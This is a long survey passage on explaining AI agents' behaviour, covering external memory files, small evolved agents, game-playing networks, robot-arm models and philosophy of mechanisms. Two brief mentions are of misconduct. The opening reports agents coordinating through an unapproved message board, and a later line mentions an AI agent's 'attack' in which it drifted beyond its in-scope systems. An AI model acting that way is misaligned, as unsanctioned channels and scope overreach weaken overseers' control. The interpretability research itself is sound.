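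*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes OpenAI agents coordinating through a shared message board that nobody had approved.

### Reading the records

When an agent stores information outside its network, some of its behaviour may also become easier to explain, because much of this external state is in plain language. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can read agents' memory files and messages, edit them, and replay the run to test their effect. For example, finding a price limit in a network's activations takes a trained probe and several controls, but if the limit is written in notes.txt, a researcher can read it and change it from £30 to £40 directly.

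One limit is the volume of logs to read. *How good are slop vestigators* tested how well AI models could investigate a large group of agents from public logs of the agents' messages. The best models covered up to 51% of the findings on the test's list. They did better with more time, so this figure may rise.

Researchers may be able to read a record without understanding it. Najarro and colleagues note that groups of agents may develop their own conventions as they work together, and they expect researchers to be able to infer the meanings from the agents' exchanges. That expectation seems reasonable for a short code used many times in a complete log, but less so for one that appears only twice in a log with gaps.

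A record also doesn't show how an agent uses it. In the run Abrahamsson and colleagues describe, the other two agents had unrelated problems but happened to save their answers under the same name, so the second agent's answer, 77, replaced the first agent's, 52. When the first agent checked the store, it found 77, noted that this was wrong, and submitted 52 anyway. A log of reads and writes would show that it had read the other agent's number, even though the number didn't change its answer.

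*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save their experience and consult it in later tasks, either as full records of earlier runs or as short written lessons. Emptying the full records or replacing them with unrelated ones usually made performance fall sharply, but similar changes to the lessons often made little difference.

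One system saved its experience only as written lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols barely lowered it. The lessons helped, but apparently not because of their content. A person reading them might have assumed that the agent was following their advice.

These tests mostly measured success, which can stay the same if an agent corrects for a bad note, just as the shopping agent recovers from a misread price at the checkout. A more direct test would change one lesson and compare the probabilities of the next action before and after. In one set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues looked inside several Qwen3 models to estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. The lessons consistently had little influence, and the record of the current run had the most.

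## Small evolved agents whose networks are fully known

When researchers fail to explain a language-model agent, it's hard to tell whether they misunderstand the network or lack information about its environment. Simulated agents with a handful of neurons help to separate these two explanations. The researcher knows every weight in the network, wrote every rule of its environment, and can pause the simulation at any moment, change one number and resume it. If the network alone still doesn't explain the behaviour, the reason can't be that the researcher lacks information about the network.

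Researchers usually set these agents' weights by artificial evolution. A program generates many random networks, scores how well each performs, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. The researcher defines success but not how to achieve it, so the evolved network needs explaining, just as a trained one does.

### Neurons that take time to respond

Most of the agents below have a continuous-time recurrent neural network. Each neuron $i$ has a state $s_i$ that changes smoothly:

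$$\tau_i\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_{j} w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The sensor input to neuron $i$ is $I_i$, and $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. The function $\sigma$ turns a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1. The parameter $g_j$ sets how sharply neuron $j$ switches on, and $\theta_j$ sets how easily it does so. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly neuron $i$ responds. Because the neurons connect in loops, activity can outlast the input that caused it.

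Given a constant input, such a network usually approaches an attractor, a state or repeating cycle that it returns to after a small push, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. A bowl with two hollows has two attractors, and the marble's starting point determines which one it reaches. When an agent moves, its input changes, which is like bending the bowl while the marble is still rolling.

A simplified agent with one neuron shows the effect. Let $e$ be the horizontal distance to an object. The neuron's state $s$ moves towards $e$, and the agent moves towards the object at speed $s$:

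$$\tau\frac{ds}{dt} = e - s, \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = -s.$$

If a researcher holds $e$ fixed, $s$ settles at $e$. In the closed loop with $\tau = 1$, the agent overshoots because the neuron is still responding to where the object was. An object that starts 10 units to one side reaches about 1.6 units on the other side before the agent turns back. When $\tau$ is ¼ or less, the agent doesn't overshoot. The overshoot comes from the two equations together, so testing the neuron only on fixed inputs would not reveal it.

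### An agent that catches circles

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyzes an agent that moves left and right along the ground to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray gives a stronger signal when the object it hits is closer. Seven sensor neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and drive two motor neurons. The full model has 16 equations, one for each of the 14 neurons and one for each of the object's two coordinates.

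The evolutionary algorithm scored each network on 24 falls, giving higher scores for ending up under the circles and far from the diamonds. The best agent scored 99.83% on those falls and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

This agent first centres any object in its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops, but if it is a diamond, the agent pauses at the second turn and then moves away. Early in a fall, the two shapes produce nearly the same readings on the agent's seven rays, and Beer thinks the sweeping amplifies the small difference.

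The agent distinguishes circles from diamonds mostly by width. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds 42.4. Adding a single left or right corner to a circle made the agent avoid it, while a corner pointing down at the agent hardly mattered. Across several kinds of shape, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33. But it also caught some objects about 40 units wide, which it had never been tested on during evolution.

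Beer then swapped the shapes in mid-fall to find out when the agent decides. If a circle turned into a diamond after falling for a while, the agent still caught it. If the swap came a little later, the agent avoided the object, and if it came later still, the agent caught it again. The outcome became stable only when the movement was nearly complete, so a researcher would not have found a single moment at which to patch the agent's decision.

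### Three levels of explanation

Beer first analyzed the network, body and object as a single system. Plotting three of its 16 variables gave a clear picture: the object's height, its horizontal distance from the agent, and the output of interneuron 9. The runs form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right. The bundles twist around each other as the agent sweeps back and forth. When the object is a circle, they cross three times and then merge at the midline, where the agent catches it.

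Wider objects make the bundles unwind, so they miss that merger. At a width of about 40, they merge at the third crossing instead, which explains the unexpected catches. If this is right, even wider diamonds should make them merge at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide, and the agent caught some between widths of about 47.7 and 54.5, then began catching them again at about 59. This account therefore predicted behaviour on new objects without using any connection strengths, though it doesn't explain why the bundles form.

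Beer analysed the agent separately from the object. If an object is held at one spot in the agent's view, the network's input is constant, so the network approaches an attractor, which determines the speed at which the agent would eventually move. Repeating the calculation for every spot maps the regions where the agent would move to centre the object, the regions where it would move away, and a region around the midline where it would stop.

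During a real fall, the agent lags behind this map because its neurons take time to respond. It therefore overshoots the midline, as the one-neuron agent does, which produces the sweeps. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, performance dropped sharply. The agent catches a circle if it runs out of momentum inside the still region. For a diamond, the regions that push the agent away are larger and reach higher, so they turn it aside before it can settle there.

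The map also explains the widths. At height $y$, a ray of slope $m$ is $y/m$ to the side, so a centred diamond of width $w$ just touches it when

$$y = \frac{mw}{2}.$$

The top of the still region is a point of this kind, so it rises in proportion to the width and is 41% higher for a diamond 42.4 units wide than for one 30 units wide. Beer used this to calculate the widths at which each extra range of catches should begin, and the results were fairly accurate. Most of the agent's rare mistakes have a related cause. The object enters the still region while the neurons are in an unusual state, and either it leaves before they can settle or they settle when they normally wouldn't.

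The bundles and the map don't show which connections are involved. The still region exists because inhibition outweighs excitation in the interneurons when the object blocks the middle five rays or all seven. Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps in one direction. On the last sweep, interneuron 12 switches on early and shuts off interneuron 9. If this explanation is right, cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as a circle enters the still region should make the agent slide past. When the connection was cut, the agent did slide past, and it then avoided the circle.

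Beer could have predicted which connection to cut only from the analysis of the neurons, but needed the map to know when to cut it. Removing a neuron for the whole run can be less informative. Interneuron 10 is off nearly all the time, yet removing it lowered the agent's score on circles from 95.1% to 88.8%, because of a small effect at one point in the behaviour.

### Looking for a circle detector

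Beer found no neuron that detects circles or corners, and no combination of neurons that seemed to stand for width or for the decision to catch. The interneurons switch on several times as either shape falls. Beer concludes that the distinction between circles and diamonds arises from the interaction of network, body and object, not from the network alone.

A test with stationary objects supports this. When Beer held an object 75 units away, the agent centred circles and avoided diamonds. At 50 units it did the reverse. The reversal doesn't affect the outcome of a normal fall, because by the time the object is 50 units away, the agent is already under the circle or clear of the diamond.

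*Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper Fitzpatrick wrote for a course at MIT, examines the detector question in a new agent evolved from Beer's 1996 description of the task. This agent also relied on width. To find out how, Fitzpatrick gave one sensor at a time the input for a diamond while the others received the input for a circle, or the reverse. Only two of the seven sensors mattered. Their signals overlapped in time as the agent moved under a diamond, but were separated by a gap when it moved under a circle. Artificially changing the length of the gap was enough to make the agent avoid an object it would otherwise have caught.

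The activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width, so a probe on any of them would have had some success at decoding it. Fitzpatrick then slightly disturbed each interneuron at different times. Disturbing three of the five had little effect at any time, while disturbing either of the other two could reverse the outcome, but only during a short period. If the object fell on the agent's other side, the mirror-image pair of neurons mattered instead. Fitzpatrick decided that the word "representation" didn't fit an influence that was so brief and that moved between neurons.

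However, another agent that Fitzpatrick evolved did have a neuron that went high for diamonds and low for circles. The same task and layout of neurons can therefore produce networks with or without something like a detector. Beer's negative result is about one agent, and Beer acknowledges that many evolved solutions had yet to be compared.

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* (2004), a commentary on Beer's study, Clark questions how far the approach will extend. A child playing the same task as a video game might move the wrong way and know at once that it was a mistake. Beer's agent can't make this kind of mistake, because its movements are the only sign of what it has judged. Clark suggests that to describe the child, we may have to pick out the states that carry knowledge of the goal instead of treating every variable alike. Clark also doubts Beer's test for when the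 agent decides. People make firm decisions and later change them, so an agent may have already decided even if it can still reverse its choice.

Language-model agents show a gap between judgement and action, as in the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack. Researchers explaining that behaviour have to account for both what the model said and what it did, and studying Beer's agent gives them no practice at this.

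The agent is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that sorting objects into two classes requires an internal label for each class. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that very simple systems can correct mistaken ideas about what a behaviour requires, whether or not the systems count as cognitive.

### One network in two bodies

In *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network*, Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008) evolved a single network that walks in one body and performs chemotaxis (moving along a chemical gradient) in another. Candadai (2021) notes in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* that the network needs neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so its connections don't change and no chemical signal alters how its neurons respond.

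Someone who knew only the weights couldn't tell whether the network would walk or follow a gradient.

Candadai reviews another experiment from 2017 that measured how influence passes between neurons. It used transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past helps predict another's next state beyond what the second neuron's own past predicts. The pattern of influence changed with the context, although the connections stayed the same. So a circuit found in this network might depend on the context in which the researcher ran the network.

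### A neuron that settles only when it is alone

Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, looked for something a network can do in its environment but never in isolation. They simulated two identical round agents that each make a constant sound and hear the other through two sensors. Evolution rewarded the agents for getting close together and staying there. Each agent began with three neurons. The researchers removed one neuron from each, evolved the agents further, removed another, and found that one neuron each was enough. The agents spiral towards each other and then keep colliding.

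A single neuron with constant input can't oscillate. Its state would have to rise and fall through the same value, but its equation allows only one direction of change at each value. A smooth system needs at least two variables to cycle and at least three for chaos, in which behaviour never repeats and tiny differences grow. The researchers estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent of one neuron's activity. The exponent is positive if small differences grow over time and negative if they shrink.

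| Condition | What the neuron does | Largest Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Settles quickly | −0.414 |
| With the other agent | Oscillates without ever quite repeating | 0.091 |
| With the other agent, but no collisions | Settles, as the two agents come to rest on top of each other | – |

A smooth system needs at least three variables to be chaotic, and this one has five. Three describe the agents' relative position (the distance between them and the direction each one faces), and the other two describe the two neurons. Collisions also change the agents' movement abruptly, so the system isn't entirely smooth and the three-variable minimum doesn't strictly apply. The evidence for chaos is an estimate from one simulated pair, and Froese and colleagues say they don't know how typical it is.

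They use the result to argue that the neuron's activity is partly constituted by the loop, not just caused by it. Explaining the neuron doesn't require this stronger claim. If someone recorded the sound signal and played it back to the isolated neuron from the same starting state, the irregular activity would return exactly, because the neuron's equation is the same in both settings. The equation explains the activity given the input, but not why the input never settles, which depends on the other agent and the collisions.

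### Memory in an agent's position

Researchers have also traced where these systems keep information. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose an object has one of four equally likely sizes. If an agent always stops at a different place for each size, its position carries all $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information about the size. If it stops at the same place every time, its position carries no information about the size.

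This became important in a harder version of Beer's task, in which two objects fall one after the other and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first. The agent therefore has to keep some trace of the first object after it has gone. *Information and Dynamics in Brain Body Environment Systems*, the abstract of a talk by Beer (Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences), reports that evolution produced two kinds of solution, one largely inside the network and one that relied heavily on the body.

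Candadai describes agents of the second kind from a 2008 study. They moved away from the first object by a distance that depended on its size, so their position then carried nearly perfect information about that size. The position served the same purpose as the shopping agent's notes.txt. A researcher who recorded only neural activity between the first object's fall and the second's could miss that the agent stored the size in its position.

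As with a successful probe, high mutual information doesn't show that the agent uses its position. Moving the agent sideways between the two falls would test this directly. If it then treated the second object as though the first had been a different size, its position would be part of the cause of its behavior.

Feedback can make mutual information as misleading as correlation. For two jointly normal signals with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. If the signals in Kennaway's simulated controller were roughly normal, the controller's output would share about 4.5 bits with the disturbance, which the controller can't sense, and almost none with the perception, which it responds to.

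Candadai reports that in earlier work with Izquierdo, measuring information at each moment showed whether information that predicted a future stimulus came from the agent or from its environment. Averages over a whole run couldn't separate the two.

Analysing information flow can also show what different networks have in common. In a 2015 study that Candadai reviews, models of how a worm steers towards salt had very different connection strengths, but information about changes in salt concentration passed through all of them in the same pattern. Comparing the connection strengths one by one would have made these models look unrelated.

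### Activity that spreads through space

The networks described so far have connections but no physical layout. *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System* (Pak, Le Thien and Agostino, 2025) adds a physical layout to an older model of a child on a swing. The child pumps by changing the length of its body, and a single neural variable drives this in response to the body's movement. A weak response lets the swing come to rest, a stronger one keeps it going back and forth, and a very strong one makes it loop irregularly over the top.

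Pak and colleagues then let the neural and bodily activity vary along a line and spread between neighbouring points. The more it spread, the stronger the response had to be before the swing started or became chaotic. Placing the point that drives the body nearer one end of the line had a similar effect. The behaviour now depended on where signals entered and left as well as on the strengths of the connections.

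Part of this stability comes from how the model was built. Activity at both ends of the line was held at zero, so any activity that spread that far drained away. When the value at one end was raised, the swing came to rest in a still wider range of settings.

### From fourteen neurons to billions

Beer compares such agents to the frictionless planes of physics, which make a principle clear though they match no real surface. Izquierdo and Bührmann's network and the single neuron that Froese and colleagues studied illustrate that even complete knowledge of a network isn't enough to predict what it will do in an unknown environment, and the same is true of language-model agents.

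Beer's failure to find a detector in his agent is weak evidence that language models lack them. The agent's fitness depended only on where it ended up, and the object was always in view, so the agent had little need for an internal label. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict text about things that aren't present. Experiments have also found directions in language models that affect their choices, including those Wu and colleagues used to switch which tool a model calls.

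Language models have no exact counterpart to the momentum in Beer's explanation either, because their activations depend only on their weights and prompt. Text in the prompt can have a similar effect, though. For example, three turns of Mythos 5's own activity weakened a reminder of which systems were in scope.

Size is a greater obstacle. Beer found a revealing plot by trying combinations of 16 variables, and he knew the exact law governing the object's fall. A web agent's network has billions of weights, and nobody has equations that describe how a live website behaves.

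The map of responses to stationary objects might still be worth copying. For the kettle agent, a researcher could save one product page, vary the price and the amount already in the basket, and record the probability of "Add to basket" for each combination. Because the network has no lag of its own, this map would give the agent's actual response and not just a tendency. Plotting real runs on it would show which combinations the agent encounters in the shop. The map would hold only for that page and that history, and a real page has thousands of other details that could change the response.

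## Game-playing networks that have been partly explained

Beer's agent had only 14 neurons, but researchers have since explained parts of much larger networks that play simple games. They tested their explanations by changing something inside the network and letting it continue playing. The results are the best evidence so far that internal analysis can explain a model that acts.

### A maze with cheese in it

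*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

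The network is convolutional, so it processes its picture of the maze as a stack of grids, called channels. Each position in a channel corresponds to one area of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels with 256 activations each. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was.

To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues patched them from one maze into another and looked at the agent's most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, but not entirely.

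The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at the position for some other part of the maze. The agent often walked there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for every square, they used a score based on the direct path to it. If the path takes $n$ steps and the agent makes the right move at step $t$ with probability $p_t$, then

$$\text{score} = (p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

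In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. Steering the agent was especially hard when the target square was far from the route to the top-right corner. Subtracting the change in activations that the cheese causes made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to.

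The researchers could compute this score without playing out each run because a move in a maze always has the same result. Every environment factor $q$ in the formula for the probability of a run is therefore 1, so the policy's probabilities are enough to work out where the agent will go.

### Finding a plan in a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck and the puzzle can't be solved.

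In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of network called DRC that had learned the game by trial and error. It had no built-in model of how boxes move and no built-in procedure for searching through possible moves. It is recurrent, so activations carry over from one move to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. DRC networks solve more puzzles if they have to wait a few moves before starting. This suggests planning, though a complicated set of learned habits could perhaps have the same effect.

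The researchers guessed that a plan would contain two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can also be "never", if the agent will not make that move. They trained linear probes to read these facts from a layer's 32 activations for that square. The probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square's own position.

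Across the whole board, the decoded directions usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they sometimes change when one is blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves, the decoded plan matched its later moves more and more closely.

The network might still not have used the plan that the probes decoded. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short route or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short route or a long one. It normally chose the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations at the squares on the short route, and a vector for movement along the long route to the activations at that route's first square. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

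| Layer edited | Agent's route changed | Same, with random directions | Box's route changed | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random directions, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes drive the agent off it.

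This is a demanding test because the agent kept seeing the real board, where the short route was still open, and could have returned to that route. But the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the result doesn't show that a single edit would have lasted.

### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another trained DRC network and found that they could read its plan without probes. For example, one channel's activation is high on the squares from which the agent will later push a box right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels, by 41.3%.

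They then worked out from the network's weights how the plan develops:

1. Boxes and targets activate short stretches of path next to them.
2. Weights within a channel copy its activation to the next square in the channel's direction, so a path grows away from a box. Similar weights extend paths backward from the targets.
3. Weaker weights pass the activation to a channel for another direction, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
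4. Walls produce negative activations. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
5. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

This account helped the researchers repair a failure. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares and couldn't solve zigzag puzzles larger than 15 by 15, because the path faded as it got longer. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag puzzles up to 25 by 25. As a made-up example, if a path kept 90% of its strength with each new square, it would be down to 21% after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would turn the 90% into 108%, so the path would no longer fade. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic, which is plausible for a signal that grows with every square.

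The account also predicts that the agent will mistakenly take a longer route when that route connects first. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network doesn't compare the lengths of routes, even though the training reward deducted 0.1 points per step. Short routes usually win because they connect first. To test this, they planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it took the short one.

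Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's next move more often than using the probes' directions. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probes' directions. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. The researchers think the probes also rely on channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it.

The researchers found similar path channels and connections in four other DRC networks trained from different random starting points. But they couldn't label 21 of the original network's channels. They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

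### What made these explanations possible

In the strongest tests in these studies, the researchers guess what an activation represents and predict how changing it will alter the agent's route. They then make the change, let the agent keep acting on whatever it sees next, and compare the result with unedited runs or runs with random edits.

Letting the agent keep playing reveals that small errors in an explanation can compound over a run and that the agent can undo the effects of an edit. Where the agent ends up is therefore harder to predict than its next move.

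Several features of the games made this procedure practical:

- **A small, visible state.** The agent sees the whole board, and no hidden server decides what happens next.
- **Exact resets.** Researchers can start the same puzzle with and without an edit.
- **A known goal.** Either the agent solves the puzzle or it doesn't, and researchers can work out the best route.
- **Many equivalent trials.** Bush and colleagues made each set of 200 puzzles by reflecting and rotating 25 originals.
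- **A matching layout.** Each square has its own position in the network, so researchers know where to make an edit.

With a private copy of a web shop, researchers could reset the kettle agent's environment and repeat trials, but they would still lack the small state and the matching layout. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

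### Language models on a grid

A grid game written as text has all of these features except the matching layout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such games to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before each move.

Their probes recovered a blurred map of the grid. The probes usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but were much worse at finding walls. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of the cells correctly and a linear one only 39.1%. The linear probe's low accuracy makes editing harder, because Bush and colleagues' method needs a linear direction to add. After the model had reasoned, the researchers could decode its next move about 66% of the time, but they recovered its first five moves in at most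 7.3% of cases.

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes come from an imprecise map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

In preliminary tests, patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the tokens for the grid or at the last token before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as changing the grid in the prompt. Patching every layer at the last token includes the final layer, which largely determines the answer, as in the web-agent study. So neither result is strong evidence of where the model chooses its route.

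*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model on a grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, probes identified with perfect accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations absent from the probes' training data. But in three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

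They also compared editing the model's written reasoning with editing its activations. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice nearly always changed its move when it was undecided, and did so in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure. Adding a direction associated with a chosen move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

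This doesn't show that the model lacks an editable plan. Okcu and colleagues chose that part of the network because they could read how decided the model was there, not which move it favoured. The earlier reasoning was also still in the prompt, so the model could have recovered its original choice from there. They tested only single moves, not whole runs. Researchers can therefore read task information from these language models' activations too, but nobody has yet shown that editing it redirects a whole run, as editing does in Sokoban.

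### Robot arms

Researchers have edited the internals of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and tested the effects over whole runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method for steering these models through their internal representations. They demonstrated it in simulation and on a physical robot arm.

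That method holds selected neurons at a constant value. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that a constant is poorly suited to a moving robot. An arm that should lift a mug higher may also need to lower it to fit it into a microwave. They therefore let a feedback controller set the strength of the edit. If $e_t$ is the gap between the desired and actual height or speed, the strength is

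$$\alpha_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{\tau\le t} e_\tau + K_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1}).$$

The three terms respond to the current gap, the accumulated past gaps and the latest change. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, the results were:

| Steering | Height of arm | Success when steering height | Speed of arm | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 m | 71% | 14.2 cm/s | 71% |
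| Strong constant | 0.76 m | 27% | 12.3 cm/s | 2% |
| Feedback controller | 0.79 m | 71% | 14.3 cm/s | 73% |

The controller maintained the success rate but barely changed the arm's average height or speed. The researchers' preferred measures, which count only periods when the arm is high or moving fast, hardly changed on average either. The evidence was better on a different set of tasks, where a controller trained by trial and error raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 49%.

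Speed is also a strange thing to look for inside this model. Babu and colleagues point out that the model can't compute its own speed in one forward pass, because it receives only the current image at each step.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested sparse autoencoders by replacing the activations of a model called π0.5 with the autoencoders' output during full runs. One autoencoder, trained on activations averaged over 50 token positions, accounted for more than 95% of the variance in its input, but using its output reduced the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. They attribute the drop to averaging, which they say removes the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. With an autoencoder that kept the positions separate, the success rate was 81%.

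They also recorded π0.5's activations on one task and copied them into the network at every step of another. In 99.6% of 1,968 runs, the arm followed the recorded task instead of its instructions. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% and 57.0%. They repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. The arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there.

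Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. This experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because they overwrote the last two layers of the part that generates movements with copied activations. The current scene then had little chance to influence the arm, so the arm would probably repeat the recorded movements however the model represents the task. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position.

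In another experiment, they removed the instruction and edited the activations at its position in the part of the model that processes images and language, leaving the movement layers unchanged. In four of five models, the robot pursued the right goal again, while random edits and edits for the wrong task didn't have this effect. The edit supplied the goal, as raising one activation did in the maze, but the model still had to compute the movements from the camera images.

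## What counts as the mechanism when the environment takes part

An explanation of how Grant and colleagues' robots move has to include the robots' camera images, which come from outside the network. Philosophers of science have long argued about how to decide what belongs in such an explanation, and their tests apply fairly well to agents.

### Mechanisms are for something

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) defines a mechanism as a collection of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. One of its examples is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. Touch receptors turn the contact into an electrical signal, neurons pass the signal on, and muscles contract. Many other things happen inside the worm at the same time, but they aren't parts of this mechanism.

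On this definition, the worm has one mechanism for backing away, another for feeding, and so on, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. Likewise, we have to name a phenomenon before we can say what a shopping agent's mechanism is. "The agent clicks the £24 kettle on this page" and "Sam gets a suitable kettle" are different phenomena, and their mechanisms may have different parts.

### An ant on a beach

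In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a dune at an angle and goes around a pebble, and its path looks complicated. Simon attributes most of the complication to the beach. The ant may follow only a few simple rules, and another small creature with the same home might take a very similar path. Simon calls the claim that the ant is simple an empirical hypothesis. It is true if a few simple rules can account for the path, however complex the ant's cells are.

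A badly designed shop could make a fifty-step run look like an elaborate plan when the agent is only clicking the cheapest matching item. But if the environment accounted for nearly all of an agent's behavior, replacing the model would make little difference. In Liu and Han's comparison, changing the model altered more outcomes than rerunning the same one, so these agents aren't interchangeable, though this doesn't tell us how simple each one is.

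Simon applied the hypothesis to people too and counted what a person has memorised as part of the environment that their thinking adapts to. By that standard, the environment includes both the agent's notes.txt and the location of the Eiffel Tower stored in a model's weights. Simon's boundary therefore separates a few basic processes from all stored information, wherever it is.

Simon also described when a system's parts can usefully be studied separately. Imagine a perfectly insulated building with two rooms, each divided into two cubicles. Heat passes easily between cubicles in the same room, at a rate $k$, and slowly between facing cubicles in different rooms, at a rate $\epsilon$. Temperature differences then shrink roughly as

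$$e^{-2kt}\ \text{within a room}, \qquad e^{-2\epsilon t}\ \text{between rooms}.$$

If $k$ is 1 per hour and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a temperature difference within a room halves about every 21 minutes and a difference between rooms about every 35 hours. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Over a short time, each room behaves almost as if the other didn't exist, and over a long time the other room matters only through its average temperature.

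Over a short time, a language-model agent is even easier to separate than the building, because its input is fixed during a forward pass and nothing in the shop can affect the network. But over a whole run, the shop's influence doesn't reduce to an average, because a single digit that makes a price £24 or £34 can decide the purchase. A researcher can therefore isolate one decision, but can't predict how the run will end by replacing the shop with a rough summary of it.

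### Craver's test

In 2007, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for whether something belongs to a mechanism. It belongs if it is part of the system, some change to it changes the system's behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes it. To test a touch neuron in the worm, a researcher could disable the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away when touched, then touch an intact worm and see whether the neuron fires.

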